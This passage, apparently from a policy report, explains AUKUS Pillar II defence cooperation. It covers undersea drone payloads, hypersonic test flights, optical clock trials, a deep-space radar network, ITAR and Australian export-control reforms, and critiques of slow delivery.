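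Britain announced on 27 October that it would lead work on three payloads, which Felstead describes. The first is a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from many points along the drone's path to make images of the seabed as detailed as those from a much longer sensor. The second deploys sensors that detect and classify underwater threats. The third is a "non-kinetic effector", which presumably interferes with an enemy's equipment without blowing it up, perhaps with noise or false signals. The defence ministry says only that it will "generate underwater effects". Sir Stephen Lovegrove, Britain's AUKUS representative, called all three "sensor payloads", though the third does not appear to be a sensor.

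On 19 October, Australia had shown some of its own payloads for Ghost Shark, an extra-large UUV built by the Australian branch of the American company Anduril; Speartooth; and Bluebottle, an uncrewed surface vessel powered by sun, wind and waves. They included supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026). Ghost Shark's payloads included mines and a swarm of Altius-600s, small drones that circle an area before diving on a target, according to Arthur's *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (2026).

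A Ghost Shark carrying mines could close a harbour entrance or a strait without risking a crew. One carrying supply caches could leave food or ammunition for troops on a hostile coast. The ministers said some of the payloads would go to San Diego and that the work "complements" the signature project, but they did not say which payloads Britain or the United States would buy.

John Healey, then British defence secretary, promised the project more than £150 million at its launch, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). Pete Hegseth gave no American figure. Australia plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over ten years on uncrewed undersea warfare, but that sum covers far more than Pillar II.

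Ghost Shark accounts for A$1.7 billion of the Australian money. It is a national programme with an Australian contract and factory, but it contributes to Pillar II because the partners have tested it together and it can carry their payloads. Anduril delivered all three prototypes on budget, according to *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening* (Conroy, 2025). A year later the same minister, Pat Conroy, said production vehicles were reaching the navy "at an increasing rate", but he gave no number.

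The MQ-28A Ghost Bat is a jet-powered drone that Boeing developed in Australia to fly alongside crewed fighters. It first flew in February 2021, seven months before the AUKUS announcement. People sometimes mention it in discussions of Pillar II, and it is relevant to allied work on autonomy, but it is an Australian air force programme and does not appear in the defence department's list of Pillar II activities.

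### Hypersonic test flights

Pillar II's hypersonic work is mostly about testing. A hypersonic vehicle gets extremely hot, and wind tunnels cannot fully reproduce a long flight, so designers need real launches. These are expensive, often destroy the vehicle, and require a large area of empty land or sea, which is one reason Australia is a useful partner. It hosted joint experiments with the United States at Woomera, in the South Australian desert, before AUKUS.

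In November 2024 the three governments announced the Hypersonic Flight Test and Experimentation (HyFliTE) arrangement, which allowed for up to six test campaigns by 2028 and a shared budget of US$252 million. The partners can use one another's ranges and put experiments from several countries on the same flight. That should give each country more test data for its money, including data on how to detect and track hypersonic weapons.

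The first flight took place in July 2025. The Australian Department of Defence says the flight tested key equipment and reduced the risks of "future hypersonic test flights". This wording leaves open whether anything flew at hypersonic speed. Nockels was more definite in June 2026, telling the webinar that the partners had conducted "joint flight tests of hypersonic vehicles and related technologies". Neither account includes the vehicle's name or speed.

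The main series should run from 2026 to 2028 in all three countries. The department's public list of Pillar II activities includes an exercise from July 2026 but no second HyFliTE flight, though there may have been one that it has not disclosed. HyFliTE is a programme of experiments, and even after a successful test, it would take years of work to give any of the three forces a new weapon or defence.

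### Quantum clocks

The quantum group's three-year plan of experiments is called the AUKUS Quantum Arrangement. The group's most concrete public result so far is a comparison of very precise clocks.

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If an enemy jams those signals, a ship loses both its position and an accurate source of time, which military radios, encryption and sensor networks need to keep their clocks synchronised. If a ship's clock runs fast by one part in a billion, it is 86 microseconds ahead after a day, and a radio signal travels about 26 kilometres in that time. A clock 10,000 times more accurate would cut that distance to less than three metres.

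A ship with a good clock still needs motion sensors or signals from other transmitters to find its position, and errors in motion sensors build up too. But the clock lets the ship make better use of whatever signals remain and keeps its equipment synchronised with that of its allies.

The trial used optical atomic clocks, which measure time by locking a laser to a frequency that atoms absorb. Light oscillates tens of thousands of times faster than the microwaves used in ordinary atomic clocks, so optical clocks can divide time more finely. In June and July 2025 the partners compared four Australian and four American clocks at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The official count includes no British clocks. The University of Adelaide and QuantX Labs, an Australian company, each supplied two of the Australian clocks.

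Researchers cannot properly test an excellent clock against a worse one, but by running eight together they can see which ones drift from the rest. They also tested the clocks in different environmental conditions, which matters because a clock that works perfectly in a laboratory may perform badly on a rolling, vibrating ship. The Australian defence department says the results, which its account does not include, will help it analyse possible military uses. Decisions about equipping ships or aircraft with the clocks seem to be some way off.

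### Electronic warfare and cyber

The White House's April 2022 fact sheet said the partners would share their understanding of electronic warfare tools and techniques so that their forces could operate in "contested and degraded" conditions. Working together is useful because a jammer can also block a nearby ally's radios, so each partner needs to know which signals the others will use.

The late-2025 Maritime Big Play exercise included two Australian electronic warfare systems from an AUKUS innovation challenge. One was a payload named GRASSHOPPER, and the other a system for electronic deception, which generally means sending false signals to make an enemy see something that isn't there. The Australian account does not include their results. Electronic warfare is also one of the signature project's missions, and Shephard's *Five years on* lists it as a likely priority for the next stage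 of Pillar II. The electronic warfare workstream's first shared equipment may therefore be a payload on an undersea drone.

The cyber workstream is the hardest to assess because little beyond its stated aims is public. The Australian Department of Defence's public account of Pillar II activities has a section or fact sheet on each of the other five technologies, but none on cyber.

Some secrecy is unavoidable in cyber work, since describing a weakness can help an attacker and a published hacking tool soon stops working. But outsiders cannot tell whether AUKUS has produced anything new. The three countries' intelligence agencies already worked closely on cyber security through Five Eyes, and they may simply have continued doing so.

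### A radar network for deep space

The Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability (DARC) began as an American programme and is outside the eight workstreams. The three defence ministers brought it into their AUKUS plans in December 2023. They agreed that each country would host one radar site, in Western Australia, Wales and the United States.

DARC tracks satellites in and around geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where governments keep important communications and missile-warning satellites. These satellites circle the Earth once a day and stay over roughly the same longitude, so a single radar can never detect those on the far side of the planet. Three well-spaced sites can cover the whole belt. Radar also works in daylight and through cloud, when ordinary ground-based telescopes work poorly.

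The distance makes this difficult because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance. An object 36,000 kilometres away returns a signal about 1.7 million times weaker than the same object at 1,000 kilometres. Each DARC site therefore combines the signals from a field of large dishes.

The Australian DARC site, near Exmouth, is the most advanced of the three. By August 2025 the contractor, Northrop Grumman, had tracked satellites with seven of the site's 27 planned dishes. Under the 2023 timetable, the site was due to start operating in 2026. The Welsh site, at Cawdor Barracks in Pembrokeshire, was still at the planning stage in 2025, and local campaigners opposed it. The American site is scheduled last. The ministers aimed to complete the network by the end of the decade, and DARC's coverage will have a gap until all three radars are working.

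## Export controls, industry and the speed of delivery

Engineers who build payloads for one another's drones, or retrain one another's AI models, have to keep sending software, drawings and parts across borders. Until September 2024 many of those transfers needed a government permit, and the American permits caused the most trouble.

### Why American rules got in the way

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover American military equipment and the software, technical data and expert help that go with it. A company normally needs a licence from the State Department before it shares any of this with a foreigner. Emailing a design to an engineer in Adelaide counts as an export, as does showing it to a British colleague in Virginia.

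The restrictions stay with an item after it leaves the United States. An Australian company that builds an American part into its own drone generally needs the US government's permission to sell the drone to Britain. Some foreign manufacturers avoid American parts for this reason.

Waiting for a licence is a tolerable nuisance when a company is selling a finished product, but it is much worse in joint development, where several companies may change the same software every week. Defence ministries can exchange a good deal under their own agreements, which probably helps explain how the Upavon drone trial could go ahead in 2023. Companies had fewer ways to share technology without a licence.

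The United States had already tried to fix this through treaties with Britain and Australia, in force since 2012 and 2013 respectively. The treaties exempt certain transfers to approved users from licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation*. But they have their own rules on marking, record-keeping and notifying Congress, and may not cover everything the AUKUS partners want to do.

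### The 2024 reforms

Congress took a broader approach in its defence act for fiscal 2024, which offered Australia and Britain an exemption from most ITAR licensing if their export controls were comparable to American ones. In April 2024 the State Department updated Congress but did not certify that they were, as Harris (2024) reported in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* It certified both countries in August, and the exemption began on 1 September. Approved users can now exchange most ITAR items without a licence, provided the items stay within the three countries.

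Australia changed its law to qualify. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 removes the permit requirement for most exports of military and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) to approved users in the other two countries. It also tightens controls on transfers to other foreigners, which alarmed universities.

Britain introduced an open general licence, a standing permission for registered exporters who meet its conditions. British companies in the "licence-free environment" therefore still have a licence, but they don't have to apply for a new one for each export.

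### An example: drone software from Adelaide to California

Suppose a company in Adelaide has written software that helps a small surveillance drone avoid obstacles, and wants to send the software to a partner in California. It must first check that it belongs to the authorised user community, the register of approved AUKUS users, and that its partner is registered with the State Department and not barred from exporting.

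The next check is the Excluded Technology List. Software for a drone that flies a few kilometres will probably pass, but the same company's flight-control software for a drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more may count as missile technology and still need a permit.

If the software passes, the company notifies the Australian defence department that it intends to export and keeps records of the transfer. It does not have to apply for permission.

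When the Californian partner improves the code and sends it back, the American exemption applies and the partner must make similar checks under American law. Very large American sales may also require notice to Congress. If either company wants to send the software to Japan, the AUKUS exemption does not apply, even though Japan has taken part in a Pillar II trial.

### What the Australian figures show

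By June 2026 about 620 Australian entities had registered to use the exemptions. David Nockels said in the Australian Department of Defence's webinar that they had sent nearly 2,500 notifications and exported more than A$460 million of goods and technology to Britain and the United States. He concluded from these figures that the exemptions were working.

Companies are using the system, with about four notifications per registered entity. If every notification led to an export, the average export was worth roughly A$184,000. But a notification only records an intention to export, and a few large contracts could account for most of the money.

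The figures can't show how much trade the reform created, because many of these exports would have gone ahead under the old permits. Estimating that would require knowing how many permits Australia used to issue for the same trade, what the exports were worth and how long companies waited. The figures also cover defence trade in general, not just Pillar II, and include only exports from Australia, whereas the main complaint about ITAR was that technology could not easily leave the United States.

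British companies seem less enthusiastic. In September 2025 the MP Fred Thomas said that defence officials were "very proud" of their work on ITAR but that industry was less optimistic, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS/ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025). The House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) found that more British companies, especially smaller ones, needed to take up the reforms.

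### Universities and the new Australian offences

Australia's old law dealt mainly with technology leaving the country. The 2024 act also makes it an offence to give a foreign person in Australia, such as a doctoral student in a university laboratory, certain controlled technology without a permit. Other new offences cover passing on controlled items already exported from Australia and providing some military services to foreigners. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison.

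Universities and scientific bodies worried that the law would make ordinary collaboration legally risky. Australian laboratories recruit from all over the world, so a research group might need to check the nationality of everyone present before discussing a sensor or an algorithm. They also feared that making it easier to work with Britain and the United States would make it harder to work with other countries.

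The government responded by exempting fundamental research, meaning basic or applied work whose results are intended for publication and are not restricted for security reasons. It also exempted citizens of 25 friendly countries from some of the controls and delayed the new penalties until March 2025.

This exemption should protect most academics, but it is less helpful to those closest to Pillar II. A team might begin with a publishable study of underwater communication, then accept defence money on condition that it keeps some results secret. It may then lose the exemption, and a student who could previously work on the project may need a permit to continue.

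### Missile technology and the 2027 defence bill

The largest remaining gap in the export reforms involves technology covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Members apply the strictest controls to systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and normally refuse to export them. Many MTCR items are on the Excluded Technology List, which complicates work on hypersonics and long-range aerial drones. The MTCR does not cover undersea drones.

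*House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK* (Robertson, 2024) reports that two senior House Republicans complained about the remaining limits a month after the exemption began, arguing that they could hinder competition with China. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36* (McCaul, 2024), Michael McCaul had already proposed changing the missile-technology provisions. Bill Huizenga proposed a similar change the next year in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025).

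Australia hoped that the US defence bill for fiscal 2027 would settle the matter. Nockels said he had met congressional staff and that Australia had "a full court press" under way. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The bill was still unfinished in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compared the House text with one from a Senate committee.

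The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of that second text lists several AUKUS measures among its Indo-Pacific highlights, but none on missile technology. One would make an assistant secretary of defense the senior official responsible for AUKUS and extend that role until 2032. Another would require a plan to remove unnecessary AUKUS-related procedures from the manual for American contractors on protecting classified information.

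Young Kim, a Republican from California, wanted the House bill to go further. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kim, 2026) would require the State Department to review the Excluded Technology List every year for five years, then every three years, and keep only items that a law or a national security reason requires. It would also extend fast-track licensing to more kinds of transfer and require the president to report each year on the licences issued. Those reports would help fill the gap in the Australian figures by showing which items still need a licence.

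Kim also proposed ending the requirement to notify Congress of exempt exports. The Senate Armed Services Committee had listed the same change in its summary of the previous year's bill, so Kim's proposal suggests that it did not become law.

A separate bill, H.R. 3068, would end the "presumption of denial" for missile-technology exports to close allies. A House committee approved it by only 26 votes to 24, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3068 (119th)*. The case for an AUKUS exception is strong, because Australia and Britain belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime and already have advanced missile programmes or access to American missiles. But the bill also covers NATO members and US-designated major non-NATO allies, including Egypt and Qatar. Opponents can reasonably object that such a wide exception would encourage Russia and others to make exceptions for their own friends.

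Another bill to modify an AUKUS export limit went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in June 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9517 (119th)*, 2026).

### Clearances, classified information and cyber security

An export exemption allows people to share information but does not oblige them to. American officials mark some documents as closed to all foreigners, and an Australian engineer cannot read those even if export rules would allow it. When officials do agree to share something, the recipient still needs a security clearance that the sharing country accepts.

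Mott MacDonald, an engineering company, told the Defence Committee that experts who go to work for an AUKUS partner can lose their British security clearance and have to apply again when they return. They may be unable to do their old job while they wait. The committee gave the British government six months to produce a plan for recognising clearances across the three countries, and suggested an AUKUS visa. Asked about clearances in June, the minister Jarvis (2026) promised only a full response to the committee's report.

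Cyber security requirements are another common complaint. A small company may satisfy its own defence ministry that its networks are safe, then have to prove much the same to the Pentagon under a different standard. The Senate committee's bill includes grants to help small businesses pay for one level of American certification. Nockels said the partners would look for practical changes at a meeting in London in July and aim to have all three governments act on them by the end of 2026.

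### How companies take part

The London meeting was a session of the AUKUS Advanced Capabilities Industry Forum, which the governments set up in 2024. Officials use the forum to discuss policy and trade barriers with industry associations, but it does not award contracts. Australia's members include the Business Council, the Tech Council and two bodies that represent manufacturers and defence suppliers.

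Companies get those from national programmes. An Australian company might respond to an ordinary government tender or work with the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), the defence department's body for turning new technology into usable equipment. ASCA also runs Australia's part of the AUKUS innovation challenges, in which the three governments publish a military problem and invite companies and universities to solve it.

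The first challenge, on electronic warfare, opened in March 2024. In February 2025 ASCA announced two Australian winners, Advanced Design Technology and PentenAmio, with contracts worth more than A$8 million in total. The second challenge, on communicating with and controlling undersea drones, opened in March 2025 and attracted more than 275 entries from the three countries. Three Australian companies received contracts worth over A$6 million to develop their ideas and demonstrate them later in 2026, in support of the signature project.

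The Australian contracts from both challenges total a little over A$14 million, less than 1 per cent of what Australia is spending on Ghost Shark. The contracts are enough to build and test a prototype, but a company needs a much larger order afterwards to justify a production line.

Nockels said companies often ask where the Pillar II contracts are. He answered that Australia deliberately pays for the work through its normal equipment budget. A contract may serve both a national drone programme and the signature project, so it is unlikely to carry the AUKUS name alone. "Too many innovation programs have struggled because they've operated in silos," he said. Under this arrangement, each project should have an owner in the military who wants the equipment and has the money to buy it.

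### Too slow, too secret and too broad?

The Defence Committee judged progress on Pillar II "inadequate" and said the programme was "rapidly losing credibility". The UK Defence Journal reported that, in the committee's final hearing, MPs complained that industry still lacked a clear signal of what governments wanted to buy, and that ministers could not point to equipment in service on a large scale. Witnesses replied that Pillar II was a long-term effort on new technologies. This is a reasonable argument for technologies such as quantum clocks, but it is harder to reconcile with the governments' own emphasis on near-term equipment.

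Charles Edel of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was more positive about AUKUS as a whole. In *AUKUS Turns Five* (Edel 2026), he credited the partners with building "the scaffolding for deterrence" but argued that they now had to prove it would work.

Nockels answered the critics by pointing out how much of the work is classified and listing the past year's trials. Most of these were tests and demonstrations, but the critics want to know what forces can use every day. If the classified work includes better evidence, the governments could show it privately to selected members of parliament without helping an enemy.

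Secrecy also covers the management of AUKUS. The House of Commons Defence Committee asked for a public version of Sir Stephen Lovegrove's review, but Dan Jarvis told parliament in May 2026 that the government would not publish the report because it had to protect the confidentiality of American, Australian and other contributors. That is a good reason to withhold their evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold a short summary of Lovegrove's own recommendations, which the government says it has accepted.

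### Fewer projects, cheap drones or a shared problem

The Defence Committee recommends agreeing on a few priority programmes, delivering them quickly and leaving new partners until later. It also wants Australia and the United States to appoint special representatives like Lovegrove, and suggests a joint secretariat. The signature project is a step towards fewer priorities. But a shorter list will not help much if each programme still needs months to get approval in Washington, and it could displace slower research that might matter more in ten years.

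*Impact and effort* (2026), by the United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, reports a common complaint that Pillar II is a "solution in search of a problem". It recommends matching urgent military problems with technology that is already available or nearly ready. Its main proposal, modelled on the Pentagon's Replicator programme, is for the three countries to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. China has more ships and missiles, and the partners cannot build enough traditional ones to catch up in a few years. The paper cites a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, that also describes affordable autonomous systems as critical to offsetting this disadvantage.

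Factories in Australia and Britain could add to American production, and production spread across three countries would be harder for an enemy to shut down. But the Pacific is very wide, and cheap drones often have a short range. Pillar II also has no common fund to pay for thousands of them.

The centre also wants the next innovation challenge to deal with supplying troops under attack. It cites a 1991 AI planning tool that helped the United States move tanks and artillery to Saudi Arabia three weeks early. The example shows logistics software can be very useful, but Iraq did little to stop those shipments, and China would probably try much harder.

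The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), by its fellow Bryce Barros, proposes that the three countries start with an operational problem they share. They would first check whether they could solve it with equipment they already have or plan to buy, by working together better, or by changing how their forces operate. They would then direct experiments only at whatever gap remained. If the problem were tracking submarines through a strait, for instance, better sharing of sonobuoy data might do more than another drone.

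This approach would guard against buying new technology for its own sake. It might have changed the signature project, because that project starts from a type of equipment and its missions range from protecting cables to strike, logistics and electronic warfare. The risk is that the three governments could spend a long time agreeing on the problem, although their defence ministers already settled on four shared operational problems in September 2024, including supplying forces in contested areas.

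The official case for using ordinary budgets answers part of Barros's criticism, because a military owner with money is more likely to put a successful prototype into service. But ordinary budgets also leave Pillar II competing with everything else each military wants, and the owner can decide to buy something else. The Defence Committee warned that AUKUS would fail if British officials saw it as "one of many defence programmes competing for scarce resources", according to the UK Defence Journal's *Serious risks identified in new British submarine project*.

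Barros suggests judging Pillar II by how well equipment meets agreed requirements and how long it takes to go from an agreed need to first military use. The electronic warfare challenge took 11 months to produce Australian winners, and two of the resulting systems were at sea for testing by late 2025. When Nockels described the challenge in June 2026, more than two years after it opened, he gave no date for either system to enter service.
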